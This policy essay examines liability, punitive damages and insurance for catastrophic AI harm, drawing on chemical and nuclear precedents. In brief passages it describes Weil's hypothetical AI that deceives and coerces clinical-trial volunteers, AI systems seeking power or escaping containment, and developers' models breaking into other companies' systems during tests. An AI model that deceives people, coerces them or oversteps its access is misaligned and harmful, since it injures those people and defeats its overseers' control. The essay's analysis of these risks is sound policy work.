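A company can also move dangerous work outside its group. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide, Kepone, to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Allied sold it the raw materials and bought the pesticide back. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River, and Kepone dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), the company never paid because by then it was worth $32.

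Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested whether such cases were common. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company time to separate the dangerous work from its assets. Using data on small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked the liability rule changes of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that firms facing claims over workers' exposure to hazardous materials were less likely to keep all their production in-house, and that small firms in those industries produced more.

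These patterns fit the theory, but they don't prove that companies were trying to escape liability. The federal government also began regulating workplace safety much more heavily in the early 1970s, which could have changed the structure of the same industries.

Later research is more mixed. Alberini and Austin compared spills of hazardous substances across American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up waste sites rose from 27 to 40. Strict liability appeared to make spills less serious, but only after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that small firms, which had less to lose, had taken over riskier processes. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown, according to the abstract of the published version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*. Strict liability may therefore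 reduce harm overall while leaving some of the most dangerous work with the firms least able to pay for it.

The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a similar association, in which one extra layer of corporate hierarchy went with a 39 per cent increase in toxic emissions. However, companies may add layers because their plants already pollute heavily, so the layers may not have caused the increase.

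Developers cannot move a frontier training run to a firm as small as Life Sciences, because the run costs far too much. They could more easily move fine-tuning, the release of open weights or dangerous tests. Anthropic, for example, has already used an outside firm to build the test environment from which its models reached real companies' systems. Joint and several liability reduces the incentive to move such work, because the developer of the base model remains liable when the smaller firm cannot pay.

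### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

None of this helps if the damage exceeds the wealth of the whole group, or if nobody is left to sue. Weil writes in Noema that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. He proposes that when a model causes a smaller accident, courts also make the developer pay for the risk of catastrophe, by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

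Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The trial shows that the system will use harmful means to reach a goal, and the developer couldn't have been sure that this tendency would come to light in such a limited way. So Weil would make the developer pay for the worse outcomes it risked as well as for the patients' injuries.

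Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, far more than the developer could pay. The expected loss is $100 million. The release also carries a 1 in 50 chance of a smaller accident, and that accident happens. The extra award for the smaller accident is 50 times $100 million, or $5 billion. At the time of release, the developer therefore faces a 1 in 50 chance of paying an extra $5 billion. That is an expected cost of $100 million, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

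Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for each victim's award:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, here $100 million. *C*ₚ is the victim's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensation the developer could have expected to pay when it made the decision. If the smaller accident does $200 million of damage, *C*ₜ is a fiftieth of that, or $4 million. A patient who suffered $2 million of harm would get half of *N*, or $50 million, before the last part of the formula adjusts the amount.

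That part measures how closely the smaller risk and the catastrophic risk move together. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. *E*ₐ is the average for all the harms the developer could pay for. The worked case assumes that *E*ₚ and *E*ₐ are equal.

Suppose instead that half of a developer's expected compensation comes from models that deceive people, with an *E*ₚ of 1, and half from models that book the wrong appointments, with an *E*ₚ of 0.2. The average *E*ₚ is 0.6. Of the $100 million, about $83 million would be attributed to deception and $17 million to booking errors, so the developer would have the most reason to prevent the accidents that resemble a catastrophe.

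### Whether courts could estimate the odds

A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil proposes that experts use tests of the model to estimate, for each way it could cause a catastrophe, the chance that it was capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if capable. The jury would have to judge the risk using what the developer knew or should have known at the time, without assuming that the smaller accident was bound to happen.

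Weil told Filan that juries don't have to be accurate as long as their errors don't systematically favour one side. He also argues, according to the Institute for Law & AI, that every programme for reducing AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is. This is a fair reply to people who prefer another policy, but a regulator can require a precaution without quantifying the risk exactly.

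The developer's limited assets also stop jury errors from averaging out, so small developers would pay too little on average even if juries' awards were correct on average. Suppose the correct award is $5 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $9 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with only $5 billion would pay either $1 billion or $5 billion, which averages $3 billion.

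The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula that raises damages based on how many warning signs from a list were present. This would leave juries less discretion, but Weil thinks many of the signs are matters of degree and that the formula would track the risk only loosely. He would accept a formula in a statute if it were good enough, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

### Limits on punitive awards

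American courts award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly serious misconduct. A careful developer therefore could not be made to pay Weil's extra charge, even if it were strictly liable for the accident. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to drop the misconduct requirement, but a state legislature could.

The Constitution limits punitive damages even when state law allows them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $5 billion award in the worked case is 25 times the $200 million of damage. If a court cut it to nine times the damage, or $1.8 billion, the developer's expected cost would fall from $100 million to $36 million.

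Weil thinks a statute might reduce the constitutional problem by giving developers fair notice of what they could owe. Fair notice wouldn't solve a more serious problem, which is that the Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. It said that a court may consider potential harm only to the person suing. The patients in the clinical trial could claim for the danger to themselves, but almost all of Weil's award is for danger to everyone else.

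A legislature could try to avoid these cases by collecting the charge as a civil penalty for the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Paying the state would also make sense because the patients have no special claim to money charged for a risk to the whole population. Weil himself suggests putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

### Hiding the small accidents and missing the large one

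A developer could also respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil told Filan that this worries him. His formula partly addresses this, because the fewer small accidents the developer expects, the larger the award for each one. If the developer cuts the chance of the smaller accident from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the award rises from $5 billion to $50 billion, and the expected cost of the extra charge stays at $100 million.

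Weil's proposal works only while the developer can pay the award. If the developer cuts the chance of the smaller accident to 1 in 5,000, the award rises to $500 billion. A developer with $50 billion would then have an expected cost of only $10 million, although the risk of catastrophe was the same. The award can also exceed what the developer can pay if the catastrophe itself is fairly likely. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss would require a $500 billion award even if the smaller accident were as likely as it was originally. The proposal therefore works best when catastrophe is very unlikely and smaller accidents are much more common.

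Some catastrophes may not be preceded by a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen may fail at first without hurting anyone, and then succeed. Weil replies that the threat of damages could work even if no court ever awarded them, as long as developers expect smaller accidents to be likely. He also thinks a dangerous AI system might try to gain power and fail, or pursue such a narrow goal that it doesn't try to avoid being caught. But he accepts that other policies are needed for dangers that are unlikely to produce a near miss.

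Weil's proposal also depends on a victim who is willing to sue. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face is close to the kind of case he has in mind, because better containment would reduce the risk of both small and large escapes. The prospect of a large punitive award might have persuaded Hugging Face to go to court. But even under his proposal, nobody could sue over the failed attempts in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, although they may have revealed a similar danger.

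## Whether the risk can be insured

A developer that could not pay for a large accident might buy insurance, if an insurer is willing to sell it. Victims could then collect from the insurer as well as the developer, and the developer would pay for the risk through its premium before anyone got hurt.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers generally want a risk to meet four conditions:

- They can estimate how often claims will arise and how much they will cost.
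- The largest possible loss is small enough for them to pay.
- Claims are mostly independent, so they don't all arrive in the same year.
- Moral hazard is limited. This is the policyholder's temptation to take less care because the insurer will pay.

Three kinds of AI harm meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Individual injuries | One fault across many customers | Catastrophe |
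|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency can be estimated | Partly, and better each year | Barely | No |
| Loss is bounded | Yes | Only by limits in each policy | No |
| Claims are independent | Mostly | No | No |
| Moral hazard is limited | Yes, if the insurer can inspect | Only if the insurer can inspect the developer | Only if the insurer can inspect the developer |

Even for individual injuries, insurers have few records to work from. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank study of the American market, lists losses from generative AI ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, after an airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, scored generative AI against nine standard criteria. Generative AI fully met only one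 and failed three outright, including the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to see what the policyholder is doing.

Past records also go out of date quickly. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that attackers took more than two years to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018 but about ten hours in 2026. An insurer that relied on the 2018 figure would badly underestimate hacking losses.

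### Ten thousand accidents or one shared failure

Logue's insurability condition depends on claims being independent. Independence makes an insurer's total losses more predictable. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI agent. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. In roughly 19 years out of 20, the number of claims will be between 80 and 120. An insurer with $140 million would run short less than once in 10,000 years.

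Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault in it hits them all. The expected cost is still $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $10 billion. With $140 million, it could pay each hospital 1.4 per cent of its loss.

The insurer therefore has to hold far more money, which investors will supply only for a return. If they want 8 per cent a year on whatever the premiums don't cover, the premiums come out as follows:

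| | Independent accidents | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money the insurer needs | $140 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly premium per hospital | about $10,300 | about $83,000 |

Few hospitals would pay $83,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. The insurer could afford to cover the shared failure if it limited each policy to $100,000, but then the hospitals would bear nine-tenths of the loss themselves.

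The insurer would also struggle to find out whether the yearly chance of a shared failure is 1 per cent. It can learn from about 100 claims in one year of independent accidents, but it would learn very little from ten years without a shared failure, because that would happen 90 per cent of the time if the chance were 1 per cent and 60 per cent if it were 5 per cent.

Insurers can cover hurricanes, which hit many policyholders at once, because they have long records of storms and can spread the risk across distant places such as Florida and Japan. They lack such records for frontier AI, and a fault in a popular model could cause losses in both places at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

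### What insurers sell in late 2026

Most business policies don't mention AI. CSIS reports general agreement that they cover it anyway, but Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that the lack of clear wording could lead to disputes over claims. In July, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, worked with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI to estimate that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies whose price doesn't reflect it.

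Whether a risk can be insured also depends on the kind of loss. The Geneva Association adapted an analysis by Aon of 14 AI risks under eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 13 as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. General liability and product liability policies covered physical injury and property damage from faulty AI, and cyber policies covered breaches of privacy. The software company that supplied the hospital's agent might therefore have cover for the patient's allergic reaction, but it is much less likely to have cover for the hospital's lost income.

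Insurers are now preparing to remove some of this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three main exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives the description supplied by ISO's parent company, Verisk:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from general liability cover.
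- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

Under CG 40 47, the software company would lose its cover for the allergic patient's claim. A frontier developer with that exclusion would lose cover for almost any injury its business is likely to cause. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed even broader wording, which excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A policyholder could then lose its cover because a victim alleged that AI was used, even if the allegation turned out to be false.

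According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026. They include Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, and regulators approved over 80 per cent of the requests. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 filing records across 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. State regulators had approved no standard product to replace the lost cover.

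These counts are better evidence of what insurers may do than of what they have done. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and a lawyer told Jergler that nobody will know how widely insurers apply the new wording until customers renew their policies. In Britain, some insurers are instead adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. But ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

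A few firms sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as false outputs, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Either limit would cover the hospital's $10 million loss, but not the losses from a disaster. Munich Re pays when a model's error rate exceeds a level agreed with the customer in advance. AXA XL covers some risks for companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not for companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

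Frontier developers hold more insurance, but still very little compared with the harm at issue. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill begins to apply at $1 billion in property damage, more than three times that amount.

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be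 too big* that the company's insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement.

Developers therefore mostly insure themselves, whether or not they plan to. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money Anthropic has on hand at about $131 billion. That is more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover and would pay for a very large accident. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so the money may be gone by the time victims need it.

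### How insurance changes a developer's care

Insurance can make a developer more careful or less so, depending largely on what the insurer can see. Take the developer with $50 billion that spends nothing on safety because it could never pay for $200 billion of harm. Suppose the law makes it insure the whole $200 billion, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected harm. With no safety spending, the premium is $6 billion. With $2 billion of safety spending, the premium falls to $1.6 billion, for a total cost of $3.6 billion. The developer now spends the right amount on safety, even though its assets haven't changed.

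If the insurer can't observe safety spending, it has to charge the same premium however much the developer spends, and the developer gains nothing by being careful. The poor developer was already spending nothing on safety, so its behavior doesn't change. But a developer with $200 billion, which would have spent $2 billion on safety without insurance, now spends nothing too. Insurance priced this way therefore reduces safety spending most at the companies that could have paid for their accidents.

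Insurers have several ways to avoid this. They can inspect the policyholder's work, make it pay the first part of any loss, refuse cover unless it takes particular precautions, and reject claims when it breaks the terms. They can also pay for safety research. American fire insurers founded the body that writes model fire codes in 1896, and car insurers have funded the institute behind well-known crash tests since 1959. An insurer of frontier models could require a developer to test its agents on a network with no internet access, and send someone to check that the network is isolated.

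Cyber insurance is a much less encouraging precedent, because the market grew large without doing much to make its customers safer. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security and rarely enforced their requirements. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance more attacks.

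AI insurers have the same difficulty seeing what they insure. Insurers in the Lloyd's market in London collected little data on their customers' use of AI, according to a 2025 survey. Developers also keep some of their most dangerous models from the public, which is sensible for safety but prevents insurers from testing them. Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

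*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out when the benefits of insurance are likely to outweigh the moral hazard. There must first be a problem for insurance to correct, such as companies that can't pay for the harm they cause, competition that puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, or executives who underestimate the risk. Whether insurers then correct it depends on the kind of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organised. Trout draws on many industries and focuses on how insurers have priced the risks of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism.

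Trout finds insurance most promising for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers hurt by a product can take their business elsewhere, but strangers can't punish the company that way. People also tend to misjudge rare disasters. Both problems apply to frontier developers. Trout adds that these companies are racing for market share, that rivals benefit from safety research one company pays for, and that founders of young technology companies are often overconfident.

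But Trout doesn't expect the market to produce useful insurance by itself. He recommends a law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The law would also encourage them to form one specialised insurer. A broad requirement with low coverage limits would be worse, because it would mostly cover routine harms that liability and customers already discourage. Trout also finds that insurance works best alongside no-fault liability or a rule that makes one party exclusively liable. This is a point in favour of absolute liability, since an insurer could price the chance of an accident without having to guess what a jury would consider careless.

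Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from compulsory cover, although the company did not fund the research. His preference for a single insurer makes sense given the experience with cyber insurance, because an insurer without competitors doesn't need to attract customers by asking fewer questions. But it would also face no competition on price, so a regulator would have to watch it closely.

### Captives, mutuals and catastrophe bonds

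If ordinary insurers won't sell enough cover, developers could borrow from investors or set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures the group that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, and some technology companies already use them for cyber risks. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, describes the growing use of captives to insure data centres against physical damage.

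A captive adds little for victims, because its money comes from the developer. It can help if the law keeps that money out of reach of the developer's other creditors, or if the captive buys reinsurance from outside companies. But a captive has no independent reason to question its owner's safety plans. Trout is right to propose barring developers from using a pure captive to meet an insurance requirement, because the requirement would otherwise change very little.

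A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a $10 billion accident. If each had to cover itself, they would need $50 billion in total. If the accidents are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 1 in 1,000. A mutual with $10 billion, or $2 billion from each member, would therefore almost always have enough.

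Members of a mutual insurer would also have a reason to inspect each other, because each would pay for the others' accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Unlike ordinary insurers, developers know what to look for in each other's work.

The saving disappears if the members' models fail together, as they might if all five rely on the same flawed safety technique. Competitors may also not want to show each other their unreleased models. The members could use strict entry conditions to keep out a new rival, or agree on weak standards that suit them all.

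Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside investors, who put, say, $1 billion into a trust for three years. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays for the losses and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back, and they earn extra interest for taking the risk. The cash is there from the start, so victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent, and investors with many other holdings can bear the loss.

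Catastrophe bonds for AI harm would be difficult to design because the disaster is hard to define. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed, but an AI bond would need someone to decide that a particular model caused the damage, which could take longer than the life of the bond. Investors also don't inspect laboratories. The interest rate would at least show publicly how risky they thought a developer was, but bonds would work better as extra money behind a mutual insurer than as a substitute for one.

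Governments may have to cover the largest losses. Britain helped set up a mutual reinsurer for terrorism after bombings in London in 1992 and 1993, and the United States created a federal backstop for terrorism losses in 2002. Nuclear insurance pools are an older example. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI. A backstop gets victims paid, but unless the government charges for the risk, it also gives developers less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

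### Requiring cover before release

Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous abilities. A legislature might require $100 million of cover for an ordinary model, $10 billion for one that could help attack a power grid, and $100 billion for one that could help make a pandemic pathogen. A model's dangerous abilities are a better basis for setting compulsory cover than a company's paid-up capital, which India's 1991 Act uses.

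A regulator should set the amount of coverage, using tests by independent evaluators, and insurers should set the price. The tests show what a model could do, which determines how large the harm might be, but the premium also has to reflect how likely the harm is under the developer's safeguards. A developer would have a strong incentive to make its model look weaker, since a lower score would save it money, so the evaluators and insurers would need full access to the model. The law would also have to set minimum terms, because a policy that excluded terrorism and cyberattacks would meet the requirement without covering the most likely disasters.

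Nobody currently seems to sell $10 billion of such cover, which is over 30 times what OpenAI reportedly holds, so requiring it immediately would effectively ban releases. The law could instead let developers put their own money in trust. Anthropic could set aside $10 billion, but a start-up could not, and almost no developer could set aside $100 billion. A mutual insurer with a government backstop would keep the market open to more developers, though it would take time to set up.

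Some supporters of compulsory cover may see a ban as the right result. An insurer has its own money at stake and gains nothing from an early launch, so its refusal is worth taking seriously. But insurers also refuse risks simply because they don't understand them. Under the standard exclusion, a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later injury, even though nobody thinks cost estimates endanger the public. Insurers also ignore a model's benefits to people who don't pay them premiums.

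An insurer's agreement to provide coverage does not prove that a model is safe, because an insurer with $10 billion also could not pay the full damages from a $200 billion disaster.

If an insurer refuses coverage, a regulator should therefore decide whether the release can go ahead. For the most dangerous models, the release should wait until the regulator has examined the insurer's reasons. For less dangerous ones, the developer could go ahead if it put its own money in trust. The insurance requirement should also begin before release, when staff first run the model with access to outside networks, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

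## The nuclear model of strict, exclusive and capped liability

Nuclear law is the main alternative to uncapped absolute liability for an industry that could cause a catastrophe. Like the Indian rule, it makes a company pay without proof of fault. But it also caps the amount, directs all claims to one company and requires the source of compensation to be arranged in advance.

### How the American system works

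The United States passed its nuclear liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957, after electricity companies had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance.

The Act makes fault irrelevant only after a severe release of radiation, an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must then waive most of their legal defences, so they can no longer argue that they were careful or that the victim was careless. After a smaller release, victims rely on ordinary tort law.

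The Act also channels liability to the reactor's operator. Victims can still sue the company that designed the reactor, but the operator's cover extends to anyone else who might be liable, so the same cover pays either way. Many other countries go further and bar claims against suppliers altogether. Even with channelling, Japanese lenders held up a $40 billion reactor project in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown and American officials had reassured them only verbally, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

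American reactor operators must carry insurance as a condition of their licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each site with a large reactor must have $500 million of private cover, the most that insurers currently offer. A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for this cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

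If an accident costs more than $500 million, the commission charges the owners of all 95 covered reactors an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5 per cent. These charges are called retrospective premiums because the owners pay them only after an accident. Together with the site's insurance, they total at most about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on liability.

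| Who pays | $1 billion accident | $10 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Share per reactor | $5.3 million | $100 million | $165.9 million |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | nothing | nothing | $33.7 billion |

The company that causes a $10 billion accident at its only reactor therefore pays $100 million, or 1 per cent of the damage, and so does every other company with one reactor.

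Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting $100 million for each reactor would take just over four years. So that victims don't have to wait that long, the U.S. Code requires the commission to ask Congress for an advance, or to borrow from the Treasury if Congress has approved the borrowing. The owners' later premiums repay the money with interest.

If damages exceed the cap, Congress promises to review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully. The law doesn't say where the money would come from. It leaves Congress free to tax the reactor owners, since the cap protects them only from lawsuits.

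The cap also applies per incident, so the definition of an incident can matter more than the amount of the cap. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one site failed, as at Fukushima, the limit would be $47.8 billion. A law for AI would also need to define an incident. If one fault in a model shuts down 1,000 hospitals, the developer and the hospitals will disagree about whether that was one incident or 1,000.

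### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The largest test of the American system was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked for any unused money back, which some families returned. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

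The remaining claims took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available. No American accident has used up a site's insurance, so nobody knows how well the retrospective premiums would work.

Fukushima tested a different law much more severely. Japan makes the operator liable without fault and without a cap, but it required the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to hold only 120 billion yen of cover for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, around 60 times the required cover.

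TEPCO could not have paid this by itself. In 2011 the Japanese government set up a body to give the company money for compensation, and TEPCO and the other nuclear operators repay that money over many years. In 2012 the government took control of TEPCO by investing 1 trillion yen. Japan in effect created a shared industry layer and a state backstop after the accident, whereas the United States had arranged its industry layer beforehand.

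Unlimited liability still made a difference. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment, and the victims' claims weren't capped at an amount politicians had set decades earlier. But the victims received so much compensation because the government decided to keep the company solvent. A government might not do that for an AI developer, especially a foreign one.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

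Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay to insure the worst accidents. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

The subsidy from a liability cap is hard to estimate, largely because it depends on the probability of a disaster. Suppose the worst nuclear accident would cost $100 billion, about $84 billion more than the cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident per year, the cap is worth about $840,000 per reactor per year, and if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from frontier AI differ by far more than a factor of ten, so a legislature that capped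 liability would have very little idea how large a subsidy it was giving.

Supporters reply that, in return, victims of an American reactor accident can count on up to $16.3 billion, even if the operator goes bankrupt. An uncapped claim against a single electricity company could be worth much less.

The system also gives companies a reason to inspect each other. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practices. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them on to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

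This is good evidence that competitors can police each other, but not that they need a cap to do so. The industry founded the institute in 1979 in response to Three Mile Island, 22 years after Congress first limited liability. Companies feared that another accident would turn the public and regulators against all of them, and they would have feared this under unlimited liability too. The retrospective premiums probably encourage this policing more than the cap does, because they make every owner help pay for another owner's accident.

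### India's exception to its own rule

India created absolute liability after Bhopal, but it did not apply the full rule to nuclear power. The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made operators liable without fault but capped their liability for power reactors at Rs 15 billion per accident. Operators were not liable for accidents caused by armed conflict, terrorism or an exceptional natural disaster, though victims could still receive compensation from the government. The Act therefore brought back a version of the act of God defence that the Supreme Court had removed for chemical companies.

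Under the Act, an operator that had paid victims could recover the money from a supplier if defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident. Nuclear laws elsewhere normally allow this only if a contract provides for it or someone caused the damage deliberately. The provision owed a lot to the Bhopal gas leak. Parliament debated the bill just after an Indian court had convicted former Union Carbide India managers over the leak, and many Indians did not want another foreign company to escape responsibility.

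Foreign suppliers stayed away from the Indian market, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls their open-ended exposure to liability a key factor in their reluctance to enter. An insurance pool set up in 2015 to reassure them gained little support, largely because of its cost and the liability suppliers still faced, according to CSIS's *Back in Play*.

In December 2025 India's Parliament replaced the 2010 Act with the SHANTI Act, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. The new Act lets an operator recover money from a supplier only under a written contract or for deliberate damage. It also sets the operator's liability cap by reactor size. Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* lists five levels, from Rs 1 billion (about $11 million) for the smallest reactors to Rs 30 billion (about $340 million) for the largest.

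The law doubled the cap for the largest reactors but lowered it for many others. A reactor with a thermal power of 1,000 megawatts now has a cap of Rs 7.5 billion, half the old amount. The government pays the difference up to an overall ceiling of 300 million Special Drawing Rights (an international reserve unit), unless it sets a different ceiling. This is about $410 million. The Federal's *SHANTI Bill 2025 opens India's nuclear sector to private participation* compares it with the $470 million that Union Carbide paid for Bhopal. Even before adjusting for 36 years of inflation, the ceiling is lower than that settlement, which many survivors considered far too small.

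Victims may also have lost a way to recover more than the cap. The 2010 Act preserved claims under other laws, which could have let victims argue for absolute liability. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* reports that the new law bars civil courts from hearing matters the law assigns to the government and special claims bodies.

India's experience is a warning for supporters of uncapped liability for AI, because India considered absolute liability essential for chemical plants but gave it up for an industry it wanted to attract. It is also a warning about caps, since the one India set would cover only a small part of a serious accident.

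### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout would apply the nuclear model to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could identify them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). Ordinary accidents, such as the deletion of one hospital's records, would stay under other rules.

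Trout would make developers strictly liable for these events, on the grounds that they can usually prevent a catastrophe more cheaply than anyone else. They would lose most defences based on their own care or the victim's behaviour, but could still argue that a victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit her losses. This is a sensible compromise on a problem the Indian rule leaves open, since it would deny payment to a saboteur without making every victim prove that she was careful.

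Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill does not have this restriction. Trout argues that exclusive liability reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money. If a developer, a cloud provider and a software company each need cover for the same disaster, an insurer has to worry about paying three times.

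Trout's case for a cap starts from the judgment-proof problem. He argues that victims would be better off with compulsory insurance and a cap well above what a developer could pay than with unlimited liability and no insurance. He also thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to build less rather than take more care, and that unaffordable premiums would block a technology with large benefits for other people.

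The model's weak point is insurance. In his later article on insurance, Trout suggests requiring cover of about $2 billion or more, but he expects insurers to offer little more than $500 million unless the government intervenes. He would push developers to form a mutual by threatening to make insurers create a joint pool instead. Cover of $2 billion would pay for 1 per cent of a $200 billion disaster. Victims would depend for the rest on the developer's assets or on the government, which Trout wants to act as insurer of last resort.

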